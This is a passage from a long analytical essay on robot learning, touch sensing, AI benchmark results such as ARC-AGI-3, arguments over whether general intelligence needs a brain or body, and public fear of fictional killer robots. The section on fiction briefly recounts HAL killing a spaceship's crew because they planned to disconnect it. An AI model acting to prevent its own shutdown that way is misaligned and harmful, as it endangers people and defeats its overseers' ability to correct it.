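GEN-1 is also faster. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Generalist attributes this partly to its recording devices. Teleoperators tend to move slowly because of delays, a poor view and the lack of force feedback, whereas people who handle objects directly move at a natural pace.

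This also partly answers Brooks. Someone holding a gripper can feel an object through it and will adjust their movements accordingly, so the recordings may contain the effects of touch even if no sensor measures it. A robot that copies these movements still needs some way to notice when its own grip is slipping.

In August 2026 the company turned to tasks that a model had not practised. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes giving a model one recorded demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, and having it attempt the task without further training. Across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Very brief training on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83%.

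The model sometimes found methods that nobody had shown it. After training to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush, and when it had a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Generalist searched its data and found no example of a dustpan used this way, though the collection is too large to rule one out. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and says that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those it trains properly. Failing four times in ten is too often for practical work, but the model had only a single demonstration of a few seconds to learn from.

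### Transfer between robots and learning from practice

The data gap would be much harder to close if every new robot body needed its own enormous dataset, so Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.7 model could perform a task on one robot after training on recordings of it only from another. In one test, the recordings showed a small two-armed robot putting a shirt in a bag, with one arm holding the bag open. The company then ran the model on a longer, heavier robot with a single arm, which used a different method, picking up the shirt and placing it in the bag without a second arm to hold the bag open. According to Physical Intelligence, π0.7 did much better at this than the company's two earlier models, which had worked well only when the robots or tasks were more alike.

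Showing that a whole task is new is harder. Physical Intelligence's main example was a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer after a person talked it through the steps. The company found two training recordings of robots closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. The Decoder viewed a video from that dataset in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to the test. Physical Intelligence considers the recordings quite different from its test, but concedes that nobody can say with certainty which tasks are new to a model with so much training data.

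Figure claims a similar ability for humanoids. Fox (2026) reported on 8 October, in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, that the company's latest system lets its robots apply learned skills to unfamiliar homes and objects. If outsiders confirmed this, it would weaken Brooks's argument more than Physical Intelligence's results do, because that company's robots have no legs or human-like hands.

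Reinforcement learning can correct errors that remain after a robot has learned from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence found that its method more than doubled the output of an earlier model on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. In March 2026 the company introduced another method for short steps that require precision. A robot may learn from recordings to pick up a screwdriver, but lining it up quickly with a tiny screw takes more precision, some of which the robot can learn by trial and error.

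The attempts, including the bad ones, also become training data for later models. For π0.7, the company labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. The model learned from both good and clumsy attempts, and at run time the program prompted it for fast, high-quality work. When the researchers removed the labels, or left out the recordings of robots working by themselves, output fell on laundry, espresso making and box building. More data therefore helped most when labels distinguished good examples from poor ones.

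Nearly all these measurements come from the companies that sell the models. The closest thing to outside evidence comes from their customers. In a statement that Physical Intelligence published, one deployment partner reports clear gains in speed and success with each new generation, and less fatigue for the staff who step in remotely when a robot gets stuck. This testimony is useful but not independent, since it comes from a partner and appears on the supplier's own website.

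On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* announced a service that lets other companies train the models on their own recordings, so more customers may soon be able to judge the models for themselves. One early user has a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck without an operator inside. Another spent four days improving a robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some users had trouble with their network connections, because the models run mostly on remote computers. If many companies can reach high success rates without the supplier's engineers, that will be stronger evidence of what the models can do than another demonstration video.

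### Hands and touch sensors

Every robot arm in the π0.7 experiments ended in a parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart. Engineers developed this design in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than a thousand varieties. Many warehouses use suction cups instead, and retailers have adapted their packaging to suit them.

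Laboratories have built robot hands with jointed fingers for decades. Brooks says that none is yet robust, strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and that none has shown much general dexterity. Each finger needs several joints and the motors or cables to drive them, and these must all fit into a small hand that regularly knocks against things.

Robot hands need to be very durable. A warehouse robot that packed 165 items an hour for 16 hours a day would close its hand nearly a million times a year. A $10,000 jointed hand that lasted for a million grips would add one cent to the cost of handling each item. If it wore out after 20,000 grips, it would add 50 cents and need replacing about once a week. A company might then choose a gripper even if the jointed hand could do more.

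Touch sensors face the same wear and tear, because they have to be on the surface that touches the object. Motors can register some force at the joints, but Brooks does not think they could do all the sensing, since a robot also needs to feel what is happening at its skin. A sensor at the knuckle may detect that a key has met resistance but not which edge is catching.

Researchers are working on better ways to record touch. Brooks singles out a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove attached to a robot hand, which sits about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, sensors on its fingers and palm record touch, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. Brooks calls the device a step beyond video but still far from capturing everything a hand feels. He thinks investors would make faster progress if they gave university researchers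 a fifth of what they now spend on training humanoids.

The π0.7 model works from camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, so it folds laundry and makes espresso without any dedicated sense of touch. Brooks had cited Holson's household challenges as examples of what robots would find difficult, and Physical Intelligence completed most of them within about three months. Brooks evidently underestimated what a robot can do with cameras and two-fingered grippers. But his essay is about humanoids that can take over any manual job, and robots have so far mastered mostly tasks where the camera has a good view and small errors in force do little harm.

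### Forecasts and how to test them

People on both sides have a financial interest in being right. Goldberg's company makes sorting machines, Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, and the optimists sell robots, robot models or the chips that run them. The two sides' forecasts differ by at least several years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it falls due |
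|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, by a 2025 account | Humanoids do surgery, factory work and housework "within a few short years" | Around 2030 |
| Holson, after his first challenges | Useful home robots are at least six years away | About 2032 at the earliest |
| Brooks, September 2025 | The first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away | After September 2035 |
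| Brooks, September 2025 | Plenty of "humanoid" robots, many with wheels and simple grippers | About 2040 |
| Goldberg, August 2025 | General-purpose robots will eventually be common | No date |

The first row comes from The Robot Report, a trade publication, which attributes the view to "many technology leaders" and names these two. The row summarizes their opinions, so the wording may not be either man's own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks considers Musk's idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

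Brooks's ten-year forecast will be hard to score. He does not define minimal dexterity, and he expects people to keep calling machines "humanoid" even as they look less and less like humans. If a robot with wheels and two grippers were cleaning houses profitably in 2031, the companies would say they had been right, and he could reply that he had predicted this kind of machine. The optimists' forecast has a similar problem, because a humanoid that moves boxes in a factory has technically replaced a factory worker.

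Better evidence would come from tasks that depend on contact the camera can't see. A robot could take a named object out of a closed bag, pick up and light a match, or fasten a button behind a fold of cloth. Brooks's central claim would be wrong if a robot with only ordinary cameras and joint-position sensors did these things at close to human speed, with objects chosen by outsiders. If success on such tasks stopped improving while companies collected ten or a hundred times more video, he would look right.

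The most informative experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same recordings, once with touch signals and once without. If the version with touch performed much better, especially if its advantage grew with more data, that would support Brooks's view that companies have been recording the wrong things. It would also be good for the companies, because they could add touch sensors and keep collecting data. If the two versions performed equally well, that would suggest that vision contains enough information, provided the touch sensors were good enough for a fair test.

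The strength of Goldberg's objection depends on how much new data each additional task requires. Generalist's results suggest that this amount is falling quickly for short, simple tasks. If the same happened with long, delicate tasks, robots could become generally useful with far less than 876 million hours of data. But if each new kind of job still needed hundreds of hours, companies would have to build up skills one trade at a time, much as Goldberg recommends.

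## Whether general intelligence needs a copied brain or a body

Robots may need many more years to match human dexterity, and a faithful copy of a human brain is probably even further off. These delays would hold back general intelligence only if it required a copied brain or a dexterous body. The results of 2026 make it hard to believe that a machine needs a copied brain. Whether it needs a body is less clear, partly because people disagree about whether general intelligence includes physical skill.

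### Aeroplanes and birds

Schons's comparison of language models to aeroplanes is apt in one respect. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines. Both stay up by pushing air downwards, so engineers had to learn about airflow but not about a bird's muscles or nerves.

The analogy between aeroplanes and birds shows only that copying is sometimes unnecessary. Aircraft designers could measure lift, so they knew when a wing had improved, but people still disagree about how to measure intelligence. Aeroplanes also fly faster than birds and carry more, but they can't land on a twig or find their own fuel. An AI system might likewise excel at some mental work without ever becoming general.

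AI's own record is better evidence. *Don't be a crabby patty about AI* (Chopra, 2014) argued from AI's successes at the time that engineers can achieve intelligence with or without mimicking human thought, and sometimes more easily without. By contrast, *CABots and Other Neural Agents* (Huyck and Mitchell, 2018) argued that following the human model was the best way to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It recommended a body and neurons that function as ours do, since we already know that such mechanisms are sufficient. Within five years, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), language models had made substantial progress towards passing the test without a body or such neurons.

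Engineers did borrow ideas from brains, for example in designing convolutional networks. Zador and colleagues add that studies of animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, and they expect neuroscience to supply the next advances too. They may be right, but borrowing a principle takes far less knowledge than copying a brain. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies for the study of the mind, starts from the observation that AI works, although its learning algorithms have no known biological counterpart and it fails in ways that people do not.

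### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model at the time scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test.

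By September the best score was 62.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra achieved this with the Standard harness (a harness is the program that connects a model to a test), which treats every company's model alike. The model receives all the information it needs to play, but must choose what to record in the notes it carries forward. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

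| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison was unfair because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how much Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning.

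TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no solutions to the games and only lets the model keep thoughts it would otherwise lose. A person playing the same game remembers more than what they wrote down, so the adapter may even be the fairer setting for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing one model with another, and scores on it rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

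Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

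In mathematics the change took a little longer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI, and the best model solved about 5% of them when it appeared in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score up to 98%.)

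None of these systems contains a copy of a brain, and Astra's results don't depend on how the dispute over brain-likeness scores is resolved. Anyone who still thinks that general intelligence requires emulation would have to name an ability that only an emulation could have, and there are now fewer candidates than before.

### What the scores leave out

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, distrust benchmarks. They argue that prominent ones suffer from flawed questions, developers who optimise for the test, and contamination, where the answers were in the training data. FrontierMath did have flawed questions, and Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of its problems. But a wrong answer key usually makes a capable model look worse. Contamination is harder for outsiders to rule out. ARC Prize reduces the risk by scoring models on unpublished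 games. Models also cannot have memorised solutions to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI says that Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding question about networks.

The kind of task matters more. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar distinction in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately. Nobody can judge a million legal arguments that quickly and accurately, so he doubts that AI can improve at law as it did at chess. A program also can't quickly become superhuman at medicine if the necessary medical facts are still unknown.

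Astra's best results are all in fields where a computer can check the answer, so they do not refute him. But he says the same shortages of feedback and knowledge also hold back human reasoning. His argument therefore gives stronger reason to doubt that machines will soon be far better than experts in open-ended fields than to doubt that they could equal them.

Reliability is another common complaint, since small failure rates add up over a long computer task just as they do over a long robot task. Puzzlingly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. An employer would want to understand such behaviour before relying on the model. Errors on a computer are often easier to fix than errors in a kitchen, though. If code fails a test, the program can go back to the saved version, but a robot has to clean up a glass it drops.

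A new employee also gets better over months in a job, which is hard for a model whose weights no longer change. In the "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet argues that when language models appear to pick up a new skill from a few examples, they are fetching functions memorised in training and reapplying them. He created the ARC tests partly to catch systems that do only this. Astra's success makes his description less convincing, unless "reapplying" covers any use of old knowledge in new circumstances, in which case people do it too. The result concerns learning within a single game, so it doesn't show whether a model can carry what it learned in March into a different project in June. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that what a model can keep matters a great deal.

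Yann LeCun, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates LeCun's argument that human-level language requires a world model, an internal representation of how things behave, and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about learning. A large enough network could represent a world model because it can approximate a very wide range of functions, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text alone.

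Astra seems to have had something like this, at least in the games. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, tracked objects with its own shorthand, and used these to plan. LeCun could reply that the physics of a kitchen is much harder to put into rules than the mechanics of a puzzle. That is a good reason for caution about robots, but it is less clear why a program that drafts contracts or proves theorems would need to know exactly how physical objects behave.

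Landgrebe and Smith go further than the other critics and hold that general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that no model we can generate will capture how such systems behave. This is partly because the world is non-ergodic, so past statistics do not reliably describe the future. But people manage in the same world without an exact model of it, and aeroplanes fly through turbulence that nobody can predict in detail. A machine would have to cope with complexity about as well as people do, which is a lower standard than capturing it in a model.

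### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an argument that is easier to check, because it takes the form of a theorem. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, and so that a machine could think in principle. What they deny is that anyone could produce such a machine by training it on examples of human behaviour.

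Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. If the time grows as n², a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same problem takes about 10³⁰ steps, too many for today's computers to finish in a practical amount of time.

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes. Each one pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The length of the description of a situation is at most n. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

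probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and the vertical bars stand for the number of behaviours in a set. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The extra amount ε(n) can be tiny and may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it eventually stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. In this example, with d = 2 and n = 100, a success rate of 1.01% would be enough.

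van Rooij and colleagues make the engineer's job easy in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she has a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Even her method has to work only some of the time. If the task is intractable under these conditions, they reason, it must be at least as hard for real companies with messy data.

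The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of ones and zeros with a single answer, one or zero, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the answer every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which of these holds is intractable. The theorem then follows by contradiction:

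1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the programs it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best of them clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If none does, then very probably there is no such program.
5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

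van Rooij and colleagues draw strong conclusions from this. Any AI system of the next few decades, they write, is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and the impressive ones are "decoys" that will turn out to be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the result to single capacities such as language, and rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a quick way to make the pieces and join them would amount to a quick way to make the whole.

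### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer could generate quickly, including patterns designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is far more orderly. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the photographs people react to have the regular structure of natural scenes. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on Hirahara's artificial patterns. That would remove the contradiction, because nobody had assumed that the method could learn everything.

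He also shows that the argument, if sound, would rule out things computers can already do. One could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can learn to recognise them, yet computers have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average, which takes one line of code.

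On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To repair the proof, someone would have to define the pattern of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They might use algorithms that people carry out, since some of these scramble their input so thoroughly that examples don't help. But people usually need pen and paper for such work, and learning becomes easier if the training data include the written steps. Any repair would also have to account for a method's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn photographs easily because their bias is suited to them, and a bias suited to human behaviour may also exist.

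Guerzhoy claims only that it remains an open question whether human-like AI is tractable. His criticism of the proof seems decisive, because the name AI-by-Learning refers to human data but the proof needs arbitrary data.

Everyday experience with chatbots is also hard to reconcile with the stronger conclusions. There are about 10²⁸⁶ ways to fill 200 characters with letters and spaces, and almost all of them are gibberish. A language model that gives a sensible reply of that length even half the time does far better than random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that a theorem about growing difficulty allows for success in simple situations. But the theorem then doesn't show how complex a situation must be before learning fails, so it can't support a forecast for the next few decades.

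Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or computer scientists are wrong in their widespread belief that many problems have no fast solution. This counts against the broad claim that nothing could feasibly create a human-level mind. It bears less on the narrower claim about training, since evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

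### Moravec's paradox

Clumsy robots might still be a sign that machines lack something essential. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who used the retina to estimate the brain's computing power, made the best-known statement about this clumsiness in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

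Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it, so skills that feel effortless depend on a lot of complex processing we don't notice. Abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems difficult because we are bad at it.

Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* refines the explanation by arguing that a skill should be hard for machines if it is old and also made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Age alone is not enough, because basic communication is old but evolution has done little to optimise it. Perception and movement meet both conditions. The argument assumes that evolution still had room to improve these skills throughout that time, and Epoch AI does not regard the evidence for this as decisive.

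In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers talk mainly about the surprising ones. The table adds unsurprising ones, with some examples from *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, which makes the same criticism.

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
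| **Easy for machines** | Noughts and crosses, single-digit arithmetic | Searching the web, chess |
| **Hard for machines** | Playing football | Predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Anyone who considers only football and chess will see a paradox, but the other two boxes contain countless tasks that fit ordinary expectations and are rarely mentioned because they are dull.

The paradox also has a poor record as a forecast. Object recognition was a standard example of a skill machines could not acquire until deep learning largely solved it around 2012, using ideas that mostly existed when Moravec wrote. Narayanan warns that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, so people who rely on the paradox may be falsely reassured. Machines have already begun to master mobility. Humanoids now outrun people on a track but still struggle with laundry, although both tasks are easy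 for people.

The motor gap remains, but the criticism removes the supposed law behind it. That law was the reason to think that machines will stay clumsy, or that their clumsiness shows they lack something necessary for thought.

### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 that includes LeCun and several leading neuroscientists, think that an ingredient is missing. They accept Moravec's explanation and infer that adaptability and the ability to generalise from few observations already exist in basic circuits for sensing and moving. If so, most of the work of building general AI would be matching the abilities of animals, and the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

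They therefore propose an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. In 2023 no system was close to passing.

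The test would be a good measure of motor skill if the judges watched for long enough. A natural gait alone proves little, because a worm's connectome was also able to make a fly's body walk. The proposal is now less convincing as an account of how to reach general intelligence. Machines reached research-level mathematics before anyone had built a convincing artificial mouse, the reverse of the order Zador and colleagues recommended.

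They could reply that such machines are still brittle. Their example was a program that played the video game *Breakout* better than people but failed if someone changed the rules slightly or altered a few pixels. That was fair criticism of the systems they had in mind. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by not telling the player the rules at all, and Astra worked them out. Their other example, a self-driving car that brakes for an empty plastic bag, is closer to the problems robots still have.

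### People who cannot move

People disabled since birth are a better test than patients with ALS, who can go on thinking when they can no longer move but had working bodies to learn from. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, may never walk, yet most of them develop normal intelligence. The woman born without a sense of touch, whom one of Brooks's readers mentioned, works as a law clerk. These cases suggest that a person probably does not need ordinary dexterity to learn to reason. A body may still matter, because the children can see, hear and usually move a little, and their brains evolved in creatures with bodies.

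David Chapman, a former AI researcher, told Nautilus that human learning is always social and embodied, and that people mostly don't learn to dance from a book. This is probably true of dancing, but it describes how people learn, and a machine may be able to get the same knowledge elsewhere. Language models learn from text by billions of people who had bodies and wrote down much of what they found out. This second-hand knowledge has gaps, especially about force and touch, and those gaps cause the most problems for robots.

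### Definitions of general intelligence

Whether a machine without a body could be generally intelligent depends on the definition. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, this includes physical skills such as tying a shoelace, so a program without a body could not qualify, although ARC Prize's tests are entirely on-screen. Other definitions cover only mental work. The table shows how forecasts differ.

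| Definition | Physical skill | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Not required | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Must assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Hardly required | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

In July 2026, the forecast date for the harder question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, was about four years later than the date for the easier one. The robot requirement accounts for some of that gap, but we can't tell how much because the harder question also sets stricter tests of knowledge and conversation.

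The third row comes from a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. They gave the latest date, although their definition leaves out most physical work. The forecast date evidently depends at least as much on how good a machine has to be, and at how many occupations, as on whether it must do physical work. It also depends on who answers. All three forecasts are older than Astra's results, and the institute has said that recent benchmarks suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

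Two people can therefore agree on every fact about current machines and still disagree about whether general intelligence is near, because they define it differently. Someone who thinks it includes physical work such as plumbing will say it is clearly not here yet and look to forecasts for dexterity, several of which run well into the 2030s. For someone who counts only desk work, the answer is less clear and depends on how reliable machines are and how well they handle open-ended judgement.

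### Manual work and computer work

The motor gap is good evidence that machines will be slow to take over varied manual work. A plumber in an old house finds pipes in unexpected places, reaches into spaces they can't see and has to get most steps right. Repetitive warehouse jobs are already changing.

The gap does not limit how well AI could do work that people do through a computer. A program does not need hands to write software, check accounts or prove a theorem, and better grippers would not help. Progress on this work could still be slow for other reasons. Narayanan notes that factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power, even though the technology already worked.

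Many jobs combine mental and manual work. A chemist can plan an experiment at a desk, but somebody has to carry it out, and a doctor may need to feel a patient's abdomen before making a diagnosis. An AI system could plan the experiment in minutes, but the result might take weeks. In fields where new knowledge comes from handling things, clumsy robots may limit how fast even a very intelligent machine can learn, unless people do the handling for it.

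## Violent machines in fiction and the machines that exist

The popular argument ends with the killer robots of film, which have a humanlike mind, a body at least as capable as a person's, and a wish to kill. No real machine has all three. Some people conclude that fear of AI is misplaced, while others think these films make us fear the wrong thing.

### From Talos to the Terminator

The idea of a violent machine dates back at least to Greek legend, in which the god Hephaestus made Talos, a bronze automaton that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters. In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine that looks like a muscular man hunts a woman through Los Angeles.

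Some famous examples fit the pattern less well than people remember. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), talks like a person and kills all but one of a spaceship's crew, but it has no body apart from the ship it runs. It kills because the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. The main enemy in the Terminator films is also a computer system, Skynet, which starts a nuclear war and uses robots to hunt the survivors.

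The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) gives several reasons why fictional machines often have human bodies. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own form. Fictional machines also usually do human jobs, and films need actors. The machines are violent because stories depend on conflict and studios prefer to finance films that resemble past successes. None of these reasons relates to what engineers can build. In Japanese fiction, intelligent machines are more often friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

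The Royal Society's findings come from four workshops with more than 150 experts, so they are informed opinion rather than measurements. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal studied 300 works of fiction and non-fiction more systematically in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the ideas in these works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that AI will give us power over others goes with the fear that it will turn against us. In their account, the difference between a hope and its fear depends on who is in control.

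### What the public fears

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), measured responses to these hopes and fears in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Respondents said which ideas they had heard of, then rated how they felt about each idea and how likely it was on scales from 1 to 10. The table counts the three scores showing the most worry as "concerned" and the three highest scores for likelihood as "likely".

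| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us too reliant on machines and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Meet our desires so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

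Cave and colleagues label the second row "uprising", but the wording respondents saw mentions neither robots nor violence. Someone could agree with it while thinking of a program that runs the economy. The survey therefore doesn't show that 30% of British people expected anything like *The Terminator*. It provides better evidence that people confuse AI with robots, because 25% of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, too few to show what influence it had.

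Recent American polls also find worry about AI but little sign of panic. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several answers. More than half (54%) were cautious, 47% were concerned and 23% were scared. Few seemed to think machines had superhuman physical abilities. Only 14% thought AI was already better than professionals at surgery, compared with 47% for translation. But they rated AI just as low at writing novels, so doubts about its motor skill don't fully explain the low rating for surgery.

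Many voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

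### Whether films cause the fear

Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young directly tested the effect of science fiction on people's views of autonomous weapons and describe the results in Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Some questions called them "killer robots". Before giving their views on the weapons, half the sample had to say which science fiction films and series they had seen. The other half answered that question afterwards.

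Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Carpenter and Young conclude that most opposition comes from ethical and tactical objections to the weapons themselves.

The link with heavy viewing might not be causal, since people who already worry about technology may choose to watch films about it. A University of Delaware survey found that science fiction fans favoured developing AI more than other people did. Both results could be right, because someone can like AI and still object to letting it decide whom to kill. But together they make it hard to argue that films simply frighten people away from AI.

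A brief experiment can't detect what people have absorbed from fiction over a lifetime. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for this long-term influence in long interviews with 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT existed and half after. None studied science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted, though only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

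Most of the students thought the films exaggerated real problems. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away and found it much easier to describe a disaster in detail than a good future. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots, but they did not measure how often this happens, and a small group of students cannot represent the public. The risk is still plausible, and it would affect even people who know that *The Terminator* is fiction.

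### The argument that the fear is misplaced

Sceptics point out that real machines lack the minds and bodies of film robots. City AM's opinion piece *Malevolent superintelligence?* makes this case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It compares AI's abilities to those of animals, arguing that an AI-powered eye can see as well as an eagle's but that an eagle poses no risk to us. It also says there is no hint yet of general intelligence like ours, but the results of 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend.

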